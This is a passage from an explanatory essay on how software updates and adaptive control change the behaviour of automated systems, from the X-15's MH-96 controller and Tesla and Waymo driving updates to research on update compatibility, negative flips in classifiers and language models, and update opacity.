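The Defense Science Board's two remedies, a training history and rehearsal, would probably have done little here. A training history covers past experience, but the change that mattered had happened within the previous minute. Adams could not have rehearsed for an electrical fault that nobody had foreseen. A light showing that the rockets were off would have been more useful.

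### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues tried to answer this in 2008 with a computer model of the X-15 and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the adaptive gain showed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

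They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that starts from gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight and adaptively corrects them. It also accounts for saturation. If it commands 40 degrees of tail movement and the tail can move only 30, the missing 10 degrees cause part of the resulting error, which changing the gains cannot fix. The controller estimates that part, subtracts it and adapts only to the remainder. In a simulation with the same fault, the aircraft completed its flight with close to normal performance.

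The simulation supports the new design better than it explains the accident. The 80% loss is an assumption, and Thompson and Welsh's flight record shows something different, with noise pushing gains down and switching rockets off. The model's four controls are engine thrust, two tail surfaces and a rudder. It has no reaction rockets, which Adams needed at the top of the flight. An automatic controller that follows the planned path replaces the pilot, so the simulation leaves out the possibility of a pilot misreading a display. One simulated fault cannot establish Dydek and colleagues' claim that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

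### A later controller with less freedom to adapt

In 2013, NASA used an F/A-18 fighter to test an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a large rocket. The aircraft flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, covering normal and extreme conditions, with its pitch rate matched to the rocket's. The controller adds an adaptive part to a fixed-gain system. This part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillation appears. The MH-96, by contrast, raised its gain whenever it detected too little oscillation, whether or not the aircraft needed a stronger response.

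NASA re-examined the X-15 accident alongside these flights. Jeb Orr, an engineer at Draper Laboratory who worked on the review, said the team used describing-function analysis to understand the limit cycle. This method replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator at its speed limit, with its approximate effect on a steady oscillation, so engineers can calculate whether the oscillation will sustain itself. The method was already available when the X-15 was flying. Orr told NASA that designers today might have missed the problem if they had relied only on simulation.

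## Cars whose driving changes with software updates

The driver-assistance software in a modern car usually changes only when the manufacturer sends a new version wirelessly, which may happen every few weeks, whereas the MH-96 could change its gains within seconds. After an overnight update, a driver can find that the car takes a familiar bend differently than it did the day before.

Most of the evidence concerns Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed mainly on highways, and with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which extends this to other roads. Despite the names, both require a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the driver is the operator. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Passengers cannot steer, and remote staff provide guidance when a car's software sends a request for help.

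### How a new version reaches the car

A manufacturer that retrains its driving software on data from customers' cars works roughly as follows:

1. Cars on the road record short clips of events worth studying, such as a driver braking hard where the software would have carried on, and send them to the manufacturer.
2. Engineers gather many clips of the same kind and add the right answers, such as where the edge of the lane really was.
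3. They train new neural networks on the old and new data, using the company's own computers.
4. They try the new version on recorded and simulated drives, then on test cars, and often on a small group of customers.
5. The remaining cars download the new version and install it in place of the old one, usually while parked.

These cars change through periodic retraining, and an individual car does not learn from its own driving. If a driver corrects it at a junction on Monday, it will approach that junction the same way on Tuesday unless a new version has arrived. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, quote an owner who would have loved to show the car how to back into the driveway and have it repeat the manoeuvre.

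A new version may also contain changes unrelated to training. Engineers can rewrite a rule, change the threshold for a warning or stop using a sensor. The driver sees only a version number and release notes, and cannot tell from these how the car will now behave on a particular road.

### Learning what a car does

In October 2015, Tesla first switched on Autopilot in cars that people already owned. According to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), many drivers immediately tested its limits, some with their hands off the wheel on suburban streets. One admitted to ignoring warnings until his Model S swerved across the double yellow line towards an oncoming car. These drivers knew their cars had changed, since steering was a new function, but they had no experience of where it would fail.

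Even an expert can find it hard to build up experience with these cars. In *Autonomous Driving Systems*, Endsley (2017) recorded her own experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months. She reported problems with training, forming a mental model and knowing which mode the car was in, and some modes interacted in ways she did not expect. Her awareness of what was happening around her became more variable, and instead of steering continuously, she had to make a series of separate, more complex decisions.

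The study covered one driver and one car, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Endsley had spent her career studying this kind of difficulty, which made her more likely than most drivers to notice it, but also better prepared. If she struggled to form a mental model, an update that makes part of that model outdated is a real burden on the driver. The study did not compare her car with one whose software stayed the same, so it does not show how large that burden is.

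Dikmen (2017) surveyed Tesla owners and found that most checked several sources after an update, though most did not use the manual. But reading about a new function doesn't show drivers how well it works. In April 2019, Tesla let some cars change lanes by themselves once the driver had given general permission, and described the result as more "seamless" driving. Consumer Reports' *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* found that the function performed far worse than a human driver. A driver could cancel a lane change with the indicator stalk, the brake or the steering wheel, but had to notice the problem first. Endsley warned in Popular Science's *Humans don't know how to drive self-driving cars* that people supervising such systems tend to be slow to detect an error and to understand how to correct it.

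### A fault that came and went

The most detailed account of one car's behaviour across several updates comes from a driver who called himself Beastpilot online. In April 2018, he noticed that his Model X sometimes pulled left as it approached a lane divider, as if the gap between the separating lanes were a lane. Days earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a concrete divider at a similar junction in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang.

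Slashdot's *Dashcam Video Shows Tesla Steering Toward Lane Divider* describes a recurring fault reported by Beastpilot. He tried several times to notify Tesla and says he received no reply. Weeks later an update seemed to fix the problem, but it returned in October and disappeared again after a few more weeks. In March 2019 it happened a third time, in a Model 3 he had recently acquired. "The behavior of the system changes dramatically between software updates," he said. According to Futurism's *Dangerous Autonomy*, he blamed release 2019.5.15 for bringing the fault back after six months without trouble.

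He may well have been right, but one driver can't easily establish this. In his videos of the last release, the car passed the divider correctly several times before it steered at the barrier, so the fault was intermittent within a single version. Suppose a car fails on one pass in five and an update changes nothing. It would still have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of making five clean passes, so about a third of drivers who tried it five times would conclude that the update had fixed the fault. It would take 14 clean passes to bring that chance below 5%. Changes in light or road markings could also have made the fault come and go, and the third episode involved a different car.

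Which explanation is correct matters little for the driver's safety. After six months of good behaviour, he had reason to expect the car to pass the divider, and he had to intervene when it did not. Tesla could have tested the suspected releases on recordings from that junction, which is much safer than having the driver repeat the approach.

### Three cars of the same model

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, ran repeated tests of the kind that Beastpilot could not. They rented three 2018 Model 3 cars from private owners in North Carolina and tested them over 11 days in March 2020, with the same person driving throughout. Each car attempted every test ten times:

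- On a highway at 70 mph, the driver kept his hands off the wheel until the car told him to apply some force to it, then took them off again.
- On a closed track at 25 mph, Autopilot met a simulated construction site, with a yellow line that directed it into the next lane and traffic cones blocking its own.
- At 35 mph with only cruise control on, the driver nudged the wheel so that the car drifted out of its lane, to see whether it would warn him or steer back.
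- At the same speed on Autopilot, the lane markings ended before two sharp bends, and the driver ignored every request to take over.

| Result | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-off periods that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Construction site: avoided all the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Construction site: warned the driver | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
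| Lane drift: no warning and no steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Sharp bends: came to a safe stop | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

(They discarded two of Car 3's lane-drift runs because the nudge had not been enough to take it out of the lane.)

Car 2 stood out on the highway, where it bounced from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. Yet all three cars handled the bends and often failed to react to a slow drift out of the lane. A driver who judged the system by what people find difficult would have expected the opposite, because the bends look like the hardest test.

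Even the same car behaved differently from run to run. At the bends, Car 2 gave its first warning about 120 feet into the curve on five runs and about 1,250 feet into it on the other five, a difference of some 22 seconds at 35 mph. The documentation implied that the cars would remind drivers to hold the wheel every 25 seconds at highway speed, but they typically waited 32 seconds.

Car 2 had received a software update the evening before testing began, and its owner had not yet used Autopilot on the new version. The update could explain the car's trouble, but so could other differences. Car 2 had a newer computer and all-wheel drive, which the other cars lacked, and the brightness of the sky differed between tests. The owner also said that he had seen similar trouble on earlier versions, in the first hour or two after using one of Tesla's fast chargers, which counts against the update as the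 sole cause. The testers had charged the car shortly before the highway runs.

The study cannot separate these explanations because no car ran the same test on two software versions. According to the main text, Car 1 changed versions between the track and the highway, where the tasks were different, but the appendix assigns the versions to the cars differently, so even this change is uncertain. To measure an update's effect, the testers would have had to run one car through the same course many times, in similar light, before and after the update. Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge the problem, but still conclude that manufacturers' use of wireless updates for safety-critical functions needs rethinking. They may be right, but their results show only that a driver could not safely assume that one Model 3 would behave like another, or like itself on the previous run.

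### What 103 drivers reported

FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla released to selected customers from October 2020, changed more visibly than ordinary Autopilot. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022, and 82% of them had both systems. Tesla had warned FSD Beta users by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

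Seventy-three of the drivers said that Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said that FSD Beta increased it. Thirty-three found driving less stressful with Autopilot, and 19 found it more stressful with FSD Beta. Some compared supervising FSD Beta to babysitting, and one reported 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. These figures count only the people who raised each point in answer to open questions, so more might have agreed if asked directly. The contrast also does not isolate the effect of updates, since FSD Beta drove on more complicated streets.

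In their second paper on the same interviews, Nordhoff and De Winter describe how drivers responded to new releases. One driver drove each new version on the same stretches of road. If it did something very bad a few times on one stretch, the driver stopped using it there until the next release and then tried again. Another saw little point in using FSD Beta daily between updates, because it would do the same thing again. Others avoided it on unfamiliar roads, or stopped using it for a while after a bad release. One complained that several updates had not improved how it drove in the local area.

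These drivers had invented a simple form of regression testing, using the same roads as test cases. This is a sensible way to correct a mental model, but it exposes drivers to the failures in traffic. It also requires them to know that the software has changed and to have the patience to check. The participants came from Tesla forums and social media, and Tesla had chosen many FSD Beta users for their high safety scores or their role in owners' clubs. Ordinary owners probably follow version numbers less closely.

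In the study by Nordhoff and colleagues, drivers were less watchful with Autopilot, which they had come to trust, than with FSD Beta. Forty-six described failing to monitor Autopilot, and one had travelled 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Thirty-one said that FSD Beta kept them readier to take over. If an update introduces an error in a situation that the old version handled correctly, that error may be more dangerous in the system that drivers trust, because a driver who has stopped looking up has little chance of noticing it in time.

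After Tesla stopped relying on radar and used cameras alone, some interviewees blamed the change for a new surprise, "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for no visible reason. One driver then used the system only when nobody was behind. These accounts rely on drivers' memories, and the interviews do not establish that the change caused the braking.

### Updates that became recalls

A case from October 2021 shows a much clearer link between an update and a surprise. Tesla sent version 10.3 of FSD Beta to its test drivers, and within a day some reported false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla rolled cars back to the earlier version and released a fix soon afterwards. It then filed a recall of 11,704 cars with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The company traced the fault to communication between two chips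 in the car's computer, so it came from the update and not from anything the networks had learned. The braking could also surprise drivers behind these cars, who, unlike the test drivers, had not agreed to take part.

A recall can change how a car behaves. In early 2022, after NHTSA objected, Tesla used a recall to remove a function that let FSD Beta roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had included the function deliberately, and many human drivers also roll through stop signs. But pedestrians and police officers at the junction had reason to expect a full stop, and owners who were used to the rolling stops had to adjust when the function was removed.

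In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA judged that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was another wireless update, which added warnings. According to Quartz, one owner said Autopilot had become "a constant nag" that alerted him if he glanced at a side mirror or changed the radio station. Some owners reported that the update had disabled Autopilot. More warnings may well have been necessary, given how the interviewees described their attention, but a driver who didn't expect them could mistake one for a fault. In 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

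In October 2025, the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The reports alone do not show whether an update caused this behaviour.

### Robotaxis with no driver to surprise

A passenger in a Waymo car has no controls to correct the driving, and people outside may be the first to notice a change. In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo's cars had started driving more assertively, closer to how local people drove. Waymo intended this change because very cautious cars obstruct busy traffic. But regular passengers and nearby drivers had learned to expect a car that gave way readily, and a driver who cuts in assuming a Waymo will always yield is relying on how the older version behaved.

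Police officers have been surprised too. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found nobody inside whom they could ticket. This one incident does not show whether an earlier software version would have made the same turn.

School buses are a more serious case. American drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children crossing the road rely on this. By the end of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymos passing stopped buses about 20 times since August. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The district then reported more violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Bus drivers, parents and children had wrongly expected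 the cars to stop, and none of them could see which software version a car was running. The case counts as behaviour drift only if an earlier version had stopped correctly. Either way, repeated tests with real buses before the November release would have been a better check on the fix than the district's cameras.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's remote staff received so many requests from cars at once that their replies were delayed, and cars stood in the road. Waymo's software could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm this first. The power cut caused dataset shift by making dark traffic lights suddenly common across the city. Waymo then planned an update that would let its cars proceed more decisively. The update would reduce the staff's workload, but they would have to learn when the cars no longer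 sent requests.

### The case for updating quickly

Manufacturers argue that wireless updates save lives because they can correct a dangerous fault in every car within days. With a conventional recall, owners have to take their cars to a workshop, and some never do. The argument is strong when the fault is known and the correction has been tested. The rollback of version 10.3 shows the benefit, although the fault it corrected had been caused by an update.

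The evidence that updates make driving safer overall is weaker than early publicity suggested. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed the agency's first Autopilot investigation, which covered 43,781 cars. It calculated that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by nearly 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Some cars had Autosteer when new, and others received it by wireless update. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* disputed the result because many cars lacked a record of their mileage before installation. Among the minority with complete records, the crash rate rose after installation.

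Missing mileage can make the crash rate appear to fall after an update when it hasn't. Suppose two groups of cars each drive 10 million miles before an update and each have 8 crashes, a rate of 0.8 per million miles. If one group's mileage is missing and counted as zero, the calculation gives 16 crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.6 per million. If the true rate stays at 0.8 after the update, it appears to have halved. The agency's figures also covered all driving after installation, whether or not the driver had switched Autosteer on.

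Waymo has better evidence. In a published comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of roads. Waymo's own researchers did the comparison, but they published their methods and used crashes that the company had to report. The result supports the safety of the service as a whole, but it pools many software versions, so it does not show that each update was safer than the one before. A rare fault with school buses could persist while the overall crash rate stayed low.

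Critics object that rapid release turns customers into testers. FSD Beta drivers had received a warning, but other road users had not, and the interviews suggest that testing is tiring. The objection is weaker for a repair to a known fault than for a new function or a change in driving style, which is usually less urgent. Before releasing a less urgent change, a company could run the new version in the background in customers' cars while the old one drives, as the Defense Science Board proposed for military systems. It could also compare the two versions and tell drivers where the car will behave differently, such as at a particular junction on their way to work.

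## An experiment on updates that improve the system and harm the team

When a car drives worse after an update, its owner can rarely prove that the update is to blame. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying updates in an online game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Each player worked with an AI system, which for most players became more accurate halfway through. Players whose system became more accurate but also made new errors scored worse than players whose system had not improved.

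The group's workshop paper from the same year, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrates the concern with a doctor whose system predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these new errors and may make the wrong decision about some of those patients.

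### The game

The researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put each of them on an imaginary assembly line with an AI called Marvin. Every round had four steps:

1. An object appears, such as a blue square.
2. Marvin labels it as defective or not defective.
3. The player either accepts the label or chooses "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.
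4. The game shows the reward, which is 4 cents for accepting a correct label and a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

The true labels were random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin's errors followed a rule based on features that players could see. For example, it might be wrong about every object that was both blue and square. Players learned the rule more easily when it involved fewer features and had no exceptions.

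At the start, Marvin labelled 80% of the objects correctly. A player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average, because in 100 objects the 80 correct labels would earn $3.20 and the 20 wrong ones would cost $3.20. A player who knew the rule could accept the 80 correct labels, compute the other 20 and earn $3.20.

### The update

The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for three groups of players. For the first group, the rule describing its errors stayed the same. The second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the rule, for example from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so Marvin still labelled correctly everything it had before. The third group received an incompatible update, in which the new rule also involved three features but covered some objects that Marvin used to get right. The researchers compared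 all three groups with players whose Marvin did not change.

Compatible updates raised the team's score. After the incompatible update, the score fell below that of players with no update because players had to learn a new rule. It levelled off again once they had adjusted.

The payments explain why the two updates had such different effects. In the worst case, all of Marvin's new errors fall on objects that the player has learned to accept. A player who keeps the old habits then accepts 80 of every 100 objects, 65 with right labels and 15 with wrong ones, and earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20 instead of $3.20. After a compatible update, the same player still earns $3.20, and one who learns the new rule earns $3.40. Ignoring a compatible update therefore costs the player only 20 cents, but ignoring an incompatible one can wipe out nearly all of the player's earnings. Part of that gap comes from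 the heavy fine, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong label cost only 4 cents, the player who kept the old habits would still earn $2.00.

The researchers replaced Marvin's rule once rather than letting it learn during the game, so the experiment imitates periodic retraining. Its results may not hold for a system that learns in service and changes a little every day. The game also gave players feedback after every object. The doctor may have to wait a month to find out whether a patient returns, so she would probably take much longer to adjust. But her medical knowledge might help her recognise a bad prediction, which the players had no way of doing.

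### Measuring compatibility

Let A(x, u) be 1 if u is the right action in case x, and 0 if it is not. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one, update compatibility is

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)),

where both sums run over all the test cases. The lower sum counts the cases the old version got right, and the upper sum counts those that both versions got right.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases. The old version gets 800 right, and its operator knows which 200 it gets wrong and does those correctly by hand. The new version gets 850 right, but these include only 760 of the 800 that the old version got right.

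| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| New version wrong | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 760/800 = 0.95. The system's own errors fall from 200 to 150. But if the operator keeps the old habits, the team's errors rise from 0 to 40, because the operator still accepts all 800 cases that used to be safe, including the 40 that the system now gets wrong. The operator also still does 90 cases by hand that the system could now handle.

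A score of 0.95 is good by ordinary standards. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would get 85% of the old successes right, the same as its overall accuracy, and the team would make 120 errors. But small losses can accumulate because the formula compares each version only with the one before. After ten updates that each score 0.95, the system could retain as little as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of what the first version got right. An operator who returns after a year away could face all the changes at once.

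Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular operator trusts the system. If the operator in the example always double-checked 30 of the 40 cases with new errors, only 10 errors would go uncaught.

### If the operator adapts

The figure of 40 holds only if the operator learns nothing. If the new errors all occur in one recognisable kind of case, and the operator finds out quickly when a decision was wrong, three or four mistakes might be enough to reveal the pattern. If the 40 cases have nothing visible in common, the operator may realise that something is wrong without knowing where. The only safe response then is to do everything by hand, which makes the system useless.

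Operators may also fail to notice the change. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked people to identify faces in historical photographs using face-recognition software. Each person did eight searches, each run on either a 2017 or a 2021 model, without being told which. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs could switch between the models themselves and kept a diary for two weeks. People had difficulty noticing a change of model and formed conflicting theories about how the models behaved.

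Telling the operator about an update helps only if the message is specific. An operator who hears only that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% might reasonably trust the system more, and one who stopped working by hand altogether would let through 150 errors. An operator who knows exactly which cases have changed makes no errors and does only 150 cases by hand instead of 200. This is the only outcome in which the team gets the full benefit of the better system.

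Random checks are good at detecting a problem but poor at fixing it. If the operator rechecks 80 of the 800 trusted cases, the chance of finding at least one new error is about 98%. But on average those checks catch only 4 of the 40 new errors, so the operator has to treat any error they find as a warning and look for a pattern in the errors.

The example also assumes that the operator knew every weakness of the old version. Suppose instead that the operator had been missing u of its 200 errors. The update corrects 90 of the 200, or 45%. If it corrects the missed ones at the same rate, the team's errors go from u to 0.55u + 40, so the team gains from the update if u is more than about 89. An operator who accepts every answer benefits, going from 200 errors to 150, while an expert operator is worse off. Hatherley likewise expects updates to cause the most trouble for users who know the old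 version well and are confident about using it.

### Training a new version to avoid new errors

Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its loss, a number that grows as the system gives less probability to the right answer. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is that probability. The old version doesn't appear in this formula, so training has no reason to protect what it got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty they call dissonance:

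L_c = L + λ · D,

where D equals L if the old version was right about the example, and 0 if it was wrong. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, then L is about 0.92. With λ = 1, the total loss is about 1.83 if the old version was right and 0.92 if it was wrong. In effect, the penalty gives old successes 1 + λ times the weight of old failures, which can reduce accuracy. Suppose a change to the model would correct three old errors and break two old successes. It would reduce errors by one, but with λ = 1 the two broken cases count as four, so training would tend to reject the change.

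The researchers tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by training one version on 200 examples and another on 5,000, without the penalty. They averaged the results over 500 runs. The tasks were to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

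| Task | Model | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

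Logistic regression is a simple method that adds up weighted features. On the hospital task, its new version was clearly better overall but got only 40% of the cases the old version had handled correctly right. The neural network improved even more on the same task and got 76% of such cases right, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to an update's compatibility. An old version trained on just 200 examples is weak, so updates to a mature product may well be less disruptive.

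When the researchers applied the penalty and gradually increased λ, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance. Over roughly the second half of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance much more. Keeping the old version gives perfect compatibility, so a penalty that lowers performance by more than keeping it would is pointless. For logistic regression, the table puts that limit at 0.04 of AUC on reoffending, 0.05 on credit risk and 0.09 on deaths in hospital. Where compatibility would sacrifice too much accuracy, Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

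A developer can also fit the penalty to individual users, because they differ in when they trust the system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested several ways to do this. In one test, the best method for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but results varied widely, and some methods made the trade-off more than 20% worse for one user. Fitting updates to users makes copies of the system diverge, as local retraining does.

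### New errors in image classifiers and language models

Later researchers often call a new error a negative flip, and they have developed several ways to prevent it. In distillation, a model learns to copy another model's outputs, often only where that model was right. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which evens out random differences between training runs but costs more to run. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes blending the old version's weights with the new version's. Developers can also set a limit on new errors and train the best model that stays within it, or keep the old version running and choose between the two versions' answers case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

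An image classifier is especially likely to make new errors when an update adds categories, because each one is another possible wrong answer for an old image. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) protects the old categories by widening their margin, which is the lead that the right category's score has over its strongest rival. During training, the developers add a fixed bonus to the scores of all the new categories. If the bonus is 1, an old category's score has to exceed a new one's original score by more than 1 to win. The developers remove the bonus before use, and the extra lead remains. The bonus also makes the new categories too easy to learn, so the developers train the model to copy both the old version and a second model that learned all the categories without a bonus.

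On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the old version got 74.45% of its test images right. After an ordinary update, 9.15% of all test images became new errors. Ricci and colleagues' method reduced this to 6.09%, which raises compatibility from about 0.88 to 0.92. The overall error rate barely changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%. A variant of the method reduced new errors slightly further, to 6.02%, but raised the overall error rate to 34.12%. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which early gains in compatibility sacrifice little accuracy and later ones sacrifice more.

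Updates to language models can still be very incompatible with earlier versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models. Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of the problems that Qwen2.5 had solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The most extreme result came from an update to Mistral, another family of models. The new version's accuracy on a harder mathematics test was 1.8 points higher, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved.

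Some of the losses on multiple-choice tests are probably questions the old model had guessed correctly, since the models had to answer without showing any working. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off the one reasoning mode available, so the rates they measured may not apply to the much larger models in current products. But a single compatibility score is clearly not enough for a model that people use for many kinds of work. Someone using Qwen for school mathematics would hardly notice an update that would be very disruptive for someone using it for exam questions.

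Sheng and Lu also tried to predict new errors while the system was running, so that the system could send risky cases back to the old version. The new version's low confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often, but no signal worked everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence was a much weaker warning when nobody knew whether the old answer had been right, as is normal in use.

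Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old version. The clearest success was on a coding test, where this prevented 29.4% of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. That was only 5 of 17 errors, though, and they chose the warning signal after seeing the results. In another test, the old version undid so many of the new version's improvements that accuracy fell slightly. The method is promising, but the operator would have to anticipate how both versions behave and guess which one will answer.

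### Update opacity

Hatherley argues that users face a further problem, which he calls update opacity. Even an expert user cannot tell by inspecting the system why an update changed its output for the same input. A doctor might have a good explanation of today's diagnosis and still not know why last month's version gave a different one for the same symptoms.

Without that knowledge, the doctor cannot tell whether the change is an improvement or a new fault. Hatherley thinks users may give in to the new answer because they are mentally exhausted or because they assume the latest version must be the best. He also expects them to take longer to correct their mental models, so the team performs badly for longer.

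Existing remedies do little about this:

- Explanation tools, such as maps that highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, only approximate the system's reasoning, and they describe one version at a time.
- Model cards, which are short documents on a model's performance and limits, are often out of date, and their comparisons between versions are too general to help with a particular patient.
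- Further testing can show that the new version is better on average, but the average doesn't reveal what will happen to the team.

Hatherley then considers three remedies aimed at updates. A bi-factual explanation would tell the doctor why this patient received one diagnosis when a similar patient received another from the previous version. Researchers have paid little attention to such explanations, which would be approximate and could make users overconfident. Update cards would list what changed in each release, but they are impractical for a system that changes every other day, and they would describe the model in general without explaining its individual outputs. Both explanations and cards could overload a busy user. Update compatibility reduces the number of unexplained changes but lowers performance somewhat. Developers also need the correct diagnoses to measure compatibility, and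 for some conditions, such as sepsis, doctors have no agreed definition or test.

He concludes that, until something better exists, models simple enough for people to follow may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions. Such models would help, but someone who can read a model may still not notice what has changed. The two-weight system described earlier is about as readable as a model can be, yet an operator who did not redo the sum would still be surprised when it stopped at A.

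The argument also overstates how much many operators need to know why a system makes new errors. Players in the game recovered without any explanation because they learned where Marvin now failed. In the example with 1,000 cases, a list of the 40 new errors would be enough. Reasons matter more when feedback is slow or when the operator has to judge a case unlike any on the list.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, partly share this view. They treat the problem as users' lack of access to information about the changes that matter for their work. That information may not exist, be in documents that a clinician has no time to open, or be too technical to use. Reporting every change would overwhelm people, reporting none would leave them with outdated expectations, and stopping updates would let the system fall behind a changing world. They propose telling users about a change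 only when it passes a set threshold. The choice of measure is crucial, because the update in the example would count as a pure improvement if the threshold were based on overall accuracy, which would not reveal the 40 new errors.

One objection is that human experts also change their minds without explaining why. Hatherley replies that experts can at least answer questions about the change, and that one expert affects far fewer decisions than a widely used system. He accepts that the problem can arise without AI. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, recommendations on protective equipment kept changing for no clear reason, and doctors became confused and distrustful.

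### Does compatibility preserve old faults?

An update can stay close to the old version without keeping its mistakes, depending on how the developer defines closeness. The compatibility score counts only cases that the old version got right, so correcting an old fault can never lower it. The penalty for new errors is also zero wherever the old version was wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested a different penalty that makes the new version imitate all of the old one's outputs, and they point out that it encourages copying mistakes as well as successes.

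The objection is still partly right, because a strong penalty can block a correction that would make the system fail on a few cases it used to get right. If the fault could kill someone and the new errors would be minor, the developer should make the correction anyway. Both the score and the penalty count all errors equally unless the developer weights some more heavily.

Developers also have to decide which behaviour counts as correct. If Tesla's engineers had kept scoring its cars by the standard that allowed rolling stops, a full stop would have counted as a new error. They would need to judge the old version by the current standard before measuring compatibility. Otherwise, correcting the fault would lower the compatibility score.

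Even correcting a fault can surprise an operator. Suppose a system forecasts how many beds a hospital ward will need, and is right every day except Monday, when it is always ten too low. The ward manager has learned to add ten on Mondays. A new version gets Mondays right and changes nothing else, so its compatibility is a perfect 1, but the manager still adds ten and now has ten beds too many. Developers therefore need to tell operators which old faults they have corrected, as well as where the new version makes new errors.

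## AI products retrained on their users' reactions

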